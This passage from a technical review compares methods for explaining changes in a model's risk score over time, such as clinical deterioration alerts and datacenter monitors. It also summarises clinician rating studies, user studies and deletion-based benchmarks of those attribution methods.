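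| Step 2 | 2.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 3.29 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 2.20 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but each compares the current risk with a different earlier step. The risk has fallen since the previous step because the effects of the old inputs are fading, especially that of the third. It has risen since step 2 because of the third input. An explanation for someone who last looked after step 1 should also mention the second input.

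Explaining the change since the previous step is the natural choice for an automatic monitor, but it hides slow deterioration. If the risk climbs by two percentage points an hour for ten hours, no single step seems worth explaining. Explaining the change since the last alert avoids repeating what staff have already dealt with, but if they missed that alert, the new explanation leaves out the finding that caused it.

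The last clinician review is the reference time that best matches what the reader of the alert already knows. Using it requires the hospital to record when reviews happen, and opening a chart is not the same as assessing a patient. Doctors on different shifts also have different reference times. In their experiment, Hardt and colleagues assumed that the doctor finished her rounds 12 hours after admission. They compared the risk at that time with new estimates made every two hours until the evening handover at 24 hours. They used only each patient's first alert, since a doctor might have snoozed later ones, so there was never an earlier alert to use as the reference time instead of the last review.

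The system in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) sends a red alert when a patient's risk of death, or its increase since the previous day, reaches a threshold. It also produces a daily SHAP plot for every patient, but the plot explains the predicted probability, not the increase. A doctor alerted to a rise may therefore see mainly factors that have been present since admission.

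A system can let the reader choose $t_0$ if it stores its maps and subtracts them on request, which works for integrated gradients with a fixed reference sequence. At four bytes per weight, the full maps for one of Yadav and Subbian's seven-day records would take about 3.8 gigabytes. Storing only each feature's total at every step would take less than 2 megabytes but would no longer show which reading mattered.

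### New data or a new model

Retraining the model can change a patient's score without any new finding. A doctor who responded to an alert caused by this change would look for a deterioration that had not happened.

Wang describes three ways that two predictions for a wind turbine can differ. If a model that predicts brake-pad failure ten days ahead runs on January 10 and again on January 17, only the data differ. If models trained for different lead times use the same data on a single day, only the model differs. If a 20-day model runs on January 1 and a 10-day model runs on January 11, both predict the situation on January 21, but the data and the model differ. New data alone can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. In an example with a single model, a turbine's probability of failure fell by 5.5 percentage points in 20 days, and the three feature contributions that changed most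 all changed sign.

When both the data and the model have changed, running the old model on the new data separates their effects:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x_{t_1}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{t_0}) = \underbrace{f_{\text{old}}(x_{t_1}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{t_0})}_{\text{new data}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{new}}(x_{t_1}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{t_1})}_{\text{new model}}.$$

Suppose the old model gave a risk of 20% yesterday and would give 26% today, while the new model gives 35%. New data then account for 6 points and retraining for 9, but the split depends on which change is counted first. If the new model would have given 31% on yesterday's data, counting retraining first attributes 11 points to retraining and 4 to new data. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives 10 points for retraining and 5 for new data. A recurrent network has to process the whole record again for this calculation, because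 a hidden state stored by the old network isn't valid for the new one.

In *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) consider models that keep learning from a data stream and may change with every observation. They explain how the current model differs from an earlier reference model, and choosing the reference model raises the same problem as choosing $t_0$. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that a shift between versions of a language model needs its own explanation, not two separate explanations side by side. Kim and colleagues' wrapper applies the same idea to two times instead of two models.

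A score can also change because someone changed how the data are recorded. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a hospital dataset used to predict how long procedures take. A plot based on SHAP values showed that, from then on, the feature for one of the rooms made predictions worse instead of better. The same kind of plot also revealed a real, temporary configuration fault at the hospital. If a laboratory changed its units without notice, a risk model's score would change as if the patients had changed, and a faithful ranking would put the new numbers at the top.

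### Recomputing only when the score moves

Some methods are expensive to run at every update. SWING integrates gradients along four paths for each explanation, and a datacenter monitor may produce a score every ten seconds. AdaptiveDeltaXAI, the system of Rajkumar and colleagues, recomputes the SWING explanation when the score moves unusually far:

$$|p_t - \mu_{t-1}| > k\,\hat{\sigma}_{t-1}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the score and $\hat{\sigma}$ is a running average of its past deviations. The multiplier $k$ is 2.5 for temperature data and 3 for power data. The system also recomputes when the sensor readings change by an unusual amount, or when the displayed explanation is 60 steps (ten minutes) old.

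Between updates, the display shows the last explanation under the label "cached event context". For temperature, the weights fade by 3% per step, to 16% of their original size after ten minutes. The label is necessary because the old map explains an earlier change in the score. If the score has since started falling, the map may still show a sensor pushing it up. Rajkumar and colleagues therefore claim completeness only for fresh maps.

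On a simulated 48-hour stream, the system recomputed 8.09% of explanations for temperature and 4.63% for power. In a separate timing test with 101 scores, it recomputed 16.8% of explanations, and the average time for the explanation stage fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds per score. The saving should be larger on the full stream, where the system recomputed a smaller share. In another run, it recomputed 8.2% of explanations and averaged 5.4 milliseconds, compared with 66.2 when recomputing every time.

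Computing the gradients in batches instead of one at a time saved more time than scheduling did. Batching had already reduced the time from 2,626 to 62.6 milliseconds, which is fast enough for one machine when scores are ten seconds apart. Scheduling matters for a large site, where one graphics processor could explain about 160 streams in turn without it and about 1,000 with it, excluding the work of scoring.

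Rajkumar and colleagues also tested whether the system recomputes explanations at useful moments. They compared its adaptive schedule with a periodic one that produced the same number of explanations, and counted a labeled anomaly as covered if at least one fresh explanation fell within it. On three machines from the public Server Machine Dataset, coverage was 100% for the adaptive schedule and 82.8% for the periodic one. On PSM, another public dataset, coverage was 75.0% and 52.8%, respectively. These tests used a simpler version of the rule that did not monitor the sensor readings.

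The periodic and adaptive schedules both recomputed fewer than 6% of explanations. The periodic schedule did so about every 18 steps, so it can miss only anomalies shorter than that, and the adaptive schedule's advantage is in catching these brief anomalies. Coverage does not measure whether an explanation is correct, and in a deletion test by the same researchers, SWING did no better than simpler methods.

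The rule can also miss a change when one fault fades while another grows. The score may stay level, and the display can keep showing the wrong sensor until the age limit forces a new calculation. Recomputing more often would shorten that period, but Muschalik and colleagues warn that frequent updates can overwhelm users, and they let users set how large a change must be to trigger an explanation. Nobody has yet tested AdaptiveDeltaXAI's display with the engineers who would use it.

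### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods for a fixed model and a fixed $t_0$. "Old weights move" means that a later input can change the weight of an earlier one. Jang and colleagues point out that some methods, including FIT, WinIT, learned masks and a common version of occlusion, have no sign in their usual form. The last column lists the number of calculations, because running times depend on hardware. On one processor, Rajkumar and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds for integrated gradients, 31 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples and 59 for SWING.

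| Method | Consults the model | Signed | Weights sum to | Old weights move | Work per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds and risk ratios | No | Above or below 1 | Nothing meaningful | No | Table lookup |
| Additive models and networks | Part of the model | Yes | Log odds minus a constant | Yes | None beyond the score |
| Attention weights | Part of the model | No | 1 | Yes | None beyond the score |
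| RETAIN contributions | Part of the model | Yes | Log odds minus a constant | Yes | Rereading the record |
| Gradients, alone or times input | Yes | Yes | Nothing in general | Yes | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Score minus reference score | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Score minus reference score | Yes | Two runs and one backward pass |
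| Contextual decomposition | Yes | Yes | Nothing in general | Yes | One pass per input or group |
| TIMING | Yes | Yes | Nothing exact | Yes | One path of gradients |
| Step-by-step difference | Only its scores | Yes | Score change | No | One subtraction |
| Temporal integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Score minus the score with unchanged results | Yes, for inputs after $t_0$ | Gradients from $t_0$ onward |
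| Integrated gradients with the wrapper | Yes | Yes | Score change | Yes | One new map minus a stored one |
| SWING | Yes | Yes | Score change | Yes | Four paths of gradients |
| Occlusion | Yes | In some versions | Nothing in general | Yes | One run per input |
| FIT | Yes | No | Nothing in general | No | Many generated samples per new result |
| WinIT | Yes | No | Nothing in general | Yes, for a set number of steps | Generated samples for each feature and starting time |
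| Learned masks | Yes | No | Nothing in general | Yes | A new search |
| TimeSHAP | Yes | Yes | Score minus reference score | Yes | Up to 32,000 runs |
| DeltaSHAP | Yes | Yes | Score with the new results minus score without them | No | Several runs per new result |

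## Tests against clinicians' judgement

The methods in the table above can rank different results first for the same alert. Hardt and colleagues made the first direct comparison of these rankings by asking medical raters which of the selected results suggested that a patient had got worse. Temporal integrated gradients did best, but only slightly better than odds ratios. In later studies, clinicians who saw rankings next to a risk score generally liked them, but there is little evidence so far that the rankings improved their decisions.

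### Forty alerts

The comparison used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered more than 50,000 hospital stays that lasted over 24 hours. About 8% of the stays ended in death. An alert meant that a patient's predicted risk of death had risen by at least half since the morning round, to at least 0.2. The researchers picked alerts at random, but only from patients with at least 40 new events, because a doctor could simply read through a shorter list.

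The researchers trained an LSTM with a hidden state of 64 numbers for the gradient methods. Each method then selected its three highest-weighted new results, each from a different test. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts and labeled more than 800 results. They could read the patient's chart up to the end of the round and saw the selected results in random order.

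The raters scored each result from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to indicate that the patient had worsened since the round, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 5 meant a clear signal, not necessarily a large rise in risk. In the instructions, a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3 scored a 5, but a breathing rate of 32 scored only a 4, because staff record breathing rates inconsistently.

The table shows the share of selected results that counted as correct. The last column is from a second test, on kidney injury, explained below.

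| Method | Mortality alerts, top three results (95% interval) | Kidney injury, top result |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | 0.10 |
| Time-restricted gradients | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.52 |
| Time-restricted attention | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed step-by-step difference | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) | 0.47 |
| Time-diffed odds ratio | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.40 |
| Time-diffed risk ratio ("Rothman index") | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) | 0.44 |
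| Time-restricted odds ratio | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) | 0.55 |

For mortality, the interval for temporal integrated gradients lies entirely above those for random choice, gradients and attention. The odds and risk ratios also clearly beat random choice. The intervals do not show whether temporal integrated gradients are better than the ratios or the smoothed differences, or whether gradients, attention and smoothed differences are better than random choice.

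The lead of 0.05 over the ratios amounts to about 6 of the 120 results each method selected. If the intervals shrank with the square root of the number of alerts, it would take nearly 700 alerts before two methods this far apart had separate intervals. (A comparison alert by alert could need fewer, since all the methods explained the same patients, but the paper does not report one.)

Time-diffing did not help the odds ratio, which scored 0.52 with or without it. This is surprising, because the raters judged whether the patient had become worse, and time-diffing is meant to remove abnormalities that were already there. It also removes relapses, as the lactate example showed, so its gains and losses may have canceled out.

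### Extreme values and changed values

For the sepsis patient from the earlier sections, two methods with similar scores selected different kinds of evidence. The time-diffed odds ratio picked the misleading oxygen saturation, a fever and low urine output, although earlier readings had already shown a temperature of 100.8°F and low urine output. Temporal integrated gradients picked the same low urine output, as well as diastolic and mean blood pressures that fell after hours of normal readings.

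The raters accepted two of the three results in the first set and all three in the second. An attending physician who reviewed the case concluded that odds ratios are excellent at finding very abnormal values, while temporal integrated gradients seem better at finding changes from the patient's own baseline.

The count of three against two overstates the gradient method's advantage. Mean blood pressure depends heavily on diastolic pressure, so two of the method's three results describe the same fall. Each list contains two separate convincing findings, falling blood pressure and low urine output for the gradient method, and a fever and low urine output for the other. The rule that the three results must come from different tests does not prevent this double counting, because blood pressure and mean blood pressure count as separate tests.

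A doctor would want to know about both the fever and the falling pressure, but neither list contains both. The precision score doesn't measure this kind of omission, because it counts only how many of the selected results are convincing.

### A check with a known answer

The kidney-injury test needed no raters. Hardt and colleagues trained models to detect acute kidney injury, defined by either of two conditions:

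- Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl within the past 48 hours.
- Urine output has stayed below 25 ml an hour for six hours (a threshold that assumes a body weight of 50 kg).

The models had to recognize a condition that was already present, so the right answer follows from the condition's definition. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen positive cases and counted an explanation as correct if its top result was any recent creatinine or urine value.

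They give no confidence intervals for this test, but with 100 cases a precision near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.10. The five methods between 0.44 and 0.55 could therefore be equally good. Attention, at 0.30, is clearly worse than temporal integrated gradients.

Plain gradients did almost as well as the best method here, though they barely beat chance in the mortality test. The scoring rule may explain much of the difference. A gradient shows which lab tests the model is sensitive to, but it depends little on how abnormal the result is. That is enough here because any creatinine value counts, even a normal one. In the mortality test, a rater would reject a reassuring creatinine value however sensitive the model was to it.

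Time-diffing lowered the odds ratio's precision from 0.53 to 0.40. The urine condition takes six hours to meet, so some low readings may have come before the reference time. Later readings would then be no worse than earlier ones, so time-diffing would reduce their weights to zero.

Even the best method picked a wrong test in 45 of 100 cases, although only two tests matter to the definition. Some of those picks may still have reflected what the network used, since it need not rely on the tests that define the condition. Blood urea nitrogen, for example, was also eligible, and it tends to rise with creatinine when the kidneys fail. The network could have learned to rely on it, in which case an accurate explanation would have been counted as wrong.

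### What the raters could not judge

The raters did not know whether the model had used a result, so their scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. This is why a table of counts could reach 0.52 without using a model.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Gradients may have misrepresented the LSTM, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on results doctors find unconvincing. In the second case, the low score would be a warning about the model, and switching to an explanation method that doctors agree with more would hide that warning.

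Because a separate network produced the alerts, every method could explain the same 40 alerts, but those alerts may have depended on information that the explaining networks did not use or never received. Attention also needs its own network with an attention layer, and smoothed differences need another trained with the smoothing penalty. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the networks rather than the methods.

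Hardt and colleagues also hand-picked the tests that could appear, about 40 in all. They left out red cell distribution width, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size, because predictive models often use it but nobody understands well why it matters. Leaving out such tests is sensible for a bedside display, but when evaluating attribution methods it removes the inputs on which a faithful ranking and a plausible one are most likely to disagree. The omission probably raises every method's score, including that of random choice.

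Finally, the raters did not have to decide whether an alert was right or what to do about it. Hardt and colleagues leave open whether explanations help doctors recognize false alerts, and they call for a user study in a clinical setting.

### Rankings next to an alert

The later study closest to that setting is by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They trained an LSTM on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Then 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five synthetic patients, whom the researchers had made by altering real records. For each patient, the participants ranked the five features that most suggested danger. They then saw three kinds of explanation in random order and could revise their ranking after each one:

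- a list of measurements with their integrated gradients, using the median of 100 training patients as the reference sequence
- a counterfactual, which showed how a few features would have to differ for the risk to drop below the model's 95th percentile
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk above that level.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that they agreed somewhat.

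| Average response | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked afterward | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients scored highest on every measure, but by small margins. After adjustment for presentation order and differences between participants and cases, their advantage in trust was 0.17 points over counterfactuals and 0.21 over rules. When participants rated the three kinds of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

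The re-ranking count is the most useful measure because it records what participants did rather than how they felt. But the patient table showed only the 13 of the model's 55 features that appeared in at least one explanation. A clinician who was worried about something else could not say so, which may have made the explanations look closer to clinical thinking than they were.

All five patients were at high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be, so more trust was appropriate each time. The study cannot show whether the same list would also have increased trust in a false alarm. Because the reference was a median, the weights explained why each patient's risk was high rather than why it had risen.

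In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when methods disagree, interviewing 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will set off a hospital's early-warning score. For one patient, two methods each listed three factors behind the same correct alert. The first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

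The disagreement bothered the participants less than one might expect. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and several said that an accurate alert mattered more to them than an accurate explanation. This suggests that a hospital's choice between temporal integrated gradients and odds ratios may matter less than the quality of its alerts. However, the researchers had deliberately picked cases in which the prediction was right. In such cases a poor explanation does little harm, because examining the patient will reveal what is wrong with them.

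Ten participants wanted the tool to show information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine facts like the length of stay. Explaining a change in the risk score fits this preference better than explaining its level, though nobody asked the participants to compare the two.

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that they like features sorted by their contribution to the risk, but are confused by decimals, negative values and outputs that do not add up to 100%. Signed weights cannot satisfy all of these preferences. If three results changed the risk by +30, +15 and −10 percentage points, their shares of the net change would be 86%, 43% and −29%. Dropping the minus sign would make the third result appear to raise the risk, and leaving that result out would make the remaining shares add up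 to 129%.

### Effects on decisions

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) measured clinicians' accuracy and speed. Its system uses a recurrent network with attention and displays a patient's risk over time next to a ranked list of features. Sixteen kidney and obstetrics clinicians each assessed five patients with the system and five without it. The kidney specialists estimated dialysis patients' risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth, so neither group was responding to a sudden alert.

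Participants reported less mental workload and more confidence with the system. The 12 with usable recordings were no faster, taking 118 seconds per case with the system and 113 without it. The eight participants whose accuracy the researchers analyzed gave 29 correct answers out of 40 with the system (72.5%) and 25 without it (62.5%), a difference well within chance. The five senior clinicians in this group improved from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 25 with the system, while the three junior ones dropped from 11 to 9 out of 15.

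Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the ranking, because the comparison condition had no risk prediction and the system also included advice written by a language model.

Confidence without accuracy is dangerous when the model is wrong. Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) tested this directly in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, where seventeen health professionals assessed the risk of sepsis using two displays. One was a static summary of the most important features with a clinical interpretation, and the other let users explore the model interactively. The professionals assessed three patients with each display, and the model's prediction was wrong for one of the three.

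Participants shifted their judgements toward the model's prediction, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. The largest fall was 40 percentage points, for false alarms with the interactive display. These changes were not visible in overall accuracy, which was nearly the same with both displays (72.5% and 74.5%).

Of the seven participants who had worked in intensive care, six (86%) resisted the wrong prediction with either display. Of the other ten, five (50%) resisted it with the static display and two (20%) with the interactive one, a difference of only three people. The static display was also faster and easier to use. Both displays explained the prediction, so the study does not show whether a bare score would have misled fewer people.

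Research on treatment advice also gives little reason to expect explanations to protect against errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians as they received safe and unsafe recommendations. The explanations did not help them reject the unsafe ones. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only a SHAP ranking, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good.

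Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, show why acceptance is a poor measure. They gave treatment advice, not input rankings, to 228 critical-care physicians. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who received a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although following the advice every time would have produced only 31.8%. Often they adjusted a poor recommendation to a better one nearby. A study that counted only how often they accepted the advice would have missed this. (Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant.)

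### The comparison nobody has made

None of these later studies measured how well clinicians decide with one attribution method compared with another, or tested an explanation of a score change against an explanation of the current score. Brown and colleagues report that earlier studies comparing kinds of explanation with clinicians had used data from only one point in time. The 2019 experiment therefore remains the only direct comparison of temporal integrated gradients with attention and odds ratios that used medical raters, and it did not involve decisions.

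Most developers do not test their explanations on clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, but few that linked the method's output to what clinicians did. For example, *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* (2025) says its platform, which displays SHAP values, has significantly greater clinical utility. Its evidence is the model's accuracy on 224 patients and the fact that the SHAP values agree with medical knowledge.

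Sivaraman and colleagues' design could be adapted to fill the gap. Experts would first decide which patients needed urgent attention. Doctors would then see the same alerts with no explanation, with the results ranked highest by temporal integrated gradients, or with those ranked highest by odds ratios. Some of the alerts would have to be false, because a list of worrying results can make any alert look justified.

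## Tests by deletion and by planted signals

Clinicians can judge whether a ranking makes medical sense, but they cannot tell whether the model used the top-ranked inputs. Researchers have tried to test this in two ways. Some train a model on synthetic series with a known cause and check whether a method ranks that cause first. Others delete the top-ranked inputs from real records and measure how much the score changes. Different methods have done best on different tests, and the best is often the one whose definition of importance is closest to the test's.

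### Three synthetic data sets

Tonekaboni and colleagues created three data sets to test FIT, their method for scoring how much of a shift in the prediction a new result accounts for. Each data set has three features:

- In Spike, every feature can have random spikes over 80 steps. The label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first feature and stays there, so the only correct answer is that one value.
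- In State, a hidden process moves between two states. The label depends on the second feature in one state and on the third feature in the other. The correct answer is the relevant feature at each step where the state changes.
- Switch-Feature follows the same idea, with three states and smoother series.

The table shows two measures of agreement with these answers. ROC area is the chance that a correct value outranks an incorrect one, so a random ranking gets 0.5. Precision-recall area depends mainly on how many of the highest-ranked values are correct.

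| Method | Spike: precision-recall area | Spike: ROC area | State: ROC area | Switch-Feature: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Augmented occlusion (values drawn from the data) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Occlusion (uniformly random values) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
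| LIME | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RETAIN | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

ROC area is a poor guide on Spike because at most one of a series' 240 values is correct. A method can rank that value above most others, and so have a high ROC area, yet still list a dozen wrong values first. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of an input, is an example. Its precision-recall area is close to that of a random ranking, which is below 0.005. RETAIN does no better than a random ranking by this measure, but its score also depends on how well its own network learned the task.

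Integrated gradients lose points on Spike because they also highlight later spikes in the first feature, which don't affect the label. But when Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a deletion test on the same data, deleting the inputs highlighted by integrated gradients lowered the model's AUC the most. It fell by 0.375, compared with 0.344 for augmented occlusion and 0.323 for FIT, though the uncertainty for integrated gradients was large (0.146). This is probably because the model can still switch its prediction at a second spike if only the first is deleted, so deleting the later spikes too lowers its AUC further.

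### The answer key

FIT's large lead on State depends on which steps count as correct. The label depends on the relevant feature at every step, but the answer key includes only the steps where the state changes. FIT measures how much the prediction has changed since the previous step, and the prediction tends to change most when the state changes. Gradient methods highlight the right feature for as long as the state lasts, so most of the steps they highlight count as errors under this key.

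Jang and colleagues used close variants of State and Switch-Feature with a different answer key, which counts the relevant feature as correct at every step. They measured average precision over different cutoffs, for which chance is about 0.33. On State, LIME scored 0.944 and FIT only 0.483, although LIME had been slightly worse than chance under the first key. On Switch-Feature, FIT scored 0.522 and integrated gradients 0.918. Two learned-mask methods did best, Enguehard's version with 0.978 and ContraLSP, which moves its replacements toward contrasting samples, with 0.970.

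Either answer key can be right, depending on what a doctor wants to know. FIT's key marks the moment of change, which suits a doctor who asks why the risk has just risen. If she asks why the risk is high, a method that highlights only the first hour of a crisis will not help her much.

Jang and colleagues object more generally that a model may not use the cause the researchers planted. A method that correctly shows the model relying on something else would then get a low score. The best reply is to make the task so simple that the model has no alternative. On Spike, the three features are independent of one another and the model's AUC was 0.99, so it must have learned to look for spikes in the first feature. This reply is weaker for State, where the label is partly random, so even a perfect model would make mistakes.

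### Deleting inputs together or one at a time

Real records don't show which inputs drove a prediction, so researchers test a ranking by deleting the inputs it places highest. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this for a recurrent network that predicts death within 48 hours from intensive-care records. They replaced the 50 highest-ranked values in each record with the previous value of the same feature. The network's AUC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking, 0.095 with ordinary occlusion and 0.056 with integrated gradients. But they ran this test on the patients whose risk had changed most, which suits FIT because it measures change. For a second network, which predicted treatments such as ventilation, the AUC fell by 0.050 with FIT's ranking and 0.068 with integrated gradients.

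A fall in AUC depends on the true outcomes as well as on the model. If the model relies on a misleading input, deleting that input may improve the predictions, so a ranking that correctly put it first would score poorly. Jang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much the prediction itself changes.

They also found that deleting several inputs together can make a bad ranking look better than a correct one. Suppose a patient's risk is 50%. A high lactate adds 20 percentage points, a reassuring blood pressure subtracts 20, and two minor results add 3 points each. A correct ranking starts with lactate and blood pressure, but deleting both leaves the risk at 50%. A bad ranking starts with the two minor results, and deleting those lowers the risk to 44%, so the bad ranking scores better.

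Deleting one input at a time avoids the cancellation. The correct ranking moves the risk from 50% to 30% and back, a total of 40 points, while the bad one moves it by only 6. Cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, is this total for the $K$ highest-ranked inputs:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(K) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(x^{\uparrow}_k) - f(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1,$$

where $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the record without its top $k$ inputs. The norm adds up the changes in the probabilities of all outcomes, which doubles the numbers when there are two. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the lowest-ranked inputs. A good ranking has a high CPD and a low CPP.

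The choice between the two procedures can reverse which ranking scores better. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated gradients of intensive-care records by signed weight and by absolute value. When they deleted the top 10% of values together, the model kept its original prediction for 85.5% of patients with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the absolute ranking. The signed ranking seemed far better on this test, and it also beat Enguehard's learned mask (93.0%). But its CPD was worse, at 0.248 against 0.342 for the absolute ranking.

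CPD can favor a ranking just because it alternates between inputs that raise the risk and inputs that lower it, since the score is more sensitive in the middle of its range than near 0% or 100%. For example, a model might predict a risk of 50% from six inputs, three that each add 2 to the log odds and three that each subtract 2. Deleting the three that raise the risk takes it down to 0.2%, and deleting the other three brings it back to 50%, for a total change of 99.5 points. Alternating between the two kinds moves the risk between 50% and 12% six times, for a total of 228 points. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and ask users not to exploit this, but ranking inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, can produce the same alternation by accident.

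### What fills the gap

A deleted value needs a replacement, and Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They ranked an LSTM's inputs with SWING, their gradient method for explaining score changes, and deleted the top-ranked values in three ways. They also measured how unusual the altered records were, using a generative model's prediction error.

| Measure | Forward-filling | Averages | Zeros |
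|---|---|---|---|
| CPD (thousandths) | 12.98 | 14.85 | 28.12 |
| How unusual the record became | 0.093 | 0.222 | 0.840 |

Replacing deleted inputs with zeros more than doubled the apparent importance of the top-ranked inputs. Part of that increase probably occurs because the altered records are unlike any in the model's training data, which is why Kim and colleagues use forward-filling.

Forward-filling, however, cannot show the importance of a value that has stayed the same, such as the second input in the running example or a heart rate that has been 130 all day. This is acceptable when explaining why the risk rose in the last hour, but misleading when explaining why it is high.

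The choice of replacement can also change which method scores highest. DeltaSHAP computes Shapley values for the newest measurements by forward-filling the ones it leaves out, and the tests in *DeltaSHAP* also use forward-filling. When the method used zeros instead and the test stayed the same, its score fell from 22.58 to 8.49, well below the 13.46 of ordinary integrated gradients. Using one random order instead of 25 lowered the score only from 22.58 to 22.14. The method's lead therefore comes mostly from using the same replacement as the test, and hardly at all from averaging over orders.

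TIMING, the masked version of integrated gradients, shows a milder effect. In a test by Jang and colleagues that replaced deleted values with zeros, it had a small lead of 0.024 over ordinary integrated gradients. The lead shrank to 0.005 when averages were used instead of zeros.

Forward-filling makes sense in DeltaSHAP because it gives the model the input it would have received if nobody had taken the measurement. But a test that makes the same assumption as the method cannot show that the assumption is right.

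The choice of replacement can also make a test informative for one class of patients and nearly useless for the other. Zeros in a normalized record describe an average patient, and most patients survive, so the model usually gives such a patient a low risk. Deleting values from a patient with a 60% risk might lower it to 5%, and this takes fewer deletions with a good ranking than with a bad one. A patient whose values are all close to average might have a risk of 5% before and after, regardless of the order of deletion. Such a test mostly measures how well a method explains high risk. Separate results for each class would reveal the problem, as would a second run with replacements from patients who died.

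### Two benchmarks that disagree about WinIT

DeltaSHAP's four developers also worked on SWING and tested the two methods on similar tasks. In both benchmarks, an LSTM predicts death within 24 hours from MIMIC-III records or sepsis within 12 hours from PhysioNet 2019 records. Forward-filling replaces the deleted values.

The table shows the MIMIC-III results. Each number averages CPD or CPP over all list lengths up to the maximum, so the inputs at the start of a list count most. The units differ between the benchmarks, so the numbers can be compared only within one benchmark.

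| Method | *DeltaSHAP*: highest-ranked deleted | *DeltaSHAP*: lowest-ranked deleted | Kim and colleagues: highest-ranked deleted | Kim and colleagues: lowest-ranked deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.6 | 3.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SWING | not tested | not tested | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| WinIT | 10.1 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 13.6 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 14.0 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
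| Augmented occlusion | 13.1 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| GradSHAP | 6.2 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| FIT | 12.6 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 8.2 | 21.6 | 1.7 | 14.3 |

DeltaSHAP beats the runner-up, DeepLIFT, by 62% when the top-ranked inputs are deleted. If loss of AUC is measured instead, FIT is slightly ahead of DeltaSHAP (0.041 against 0.040). On the sepsis data, DeltaSHAP leads augmented occlusion by 13%.

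WinIT, which measures delayed effects with generated replacement values, ranks second of 15 methods in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues but seventh of nine in the other benchmark. Among the eight methods that appear in both, it ranks first in Kim and colleagues' benchmark and sixth in the other. The gap is smaller on the sepsis data, where it ranks fourth and sixth among the same eight.

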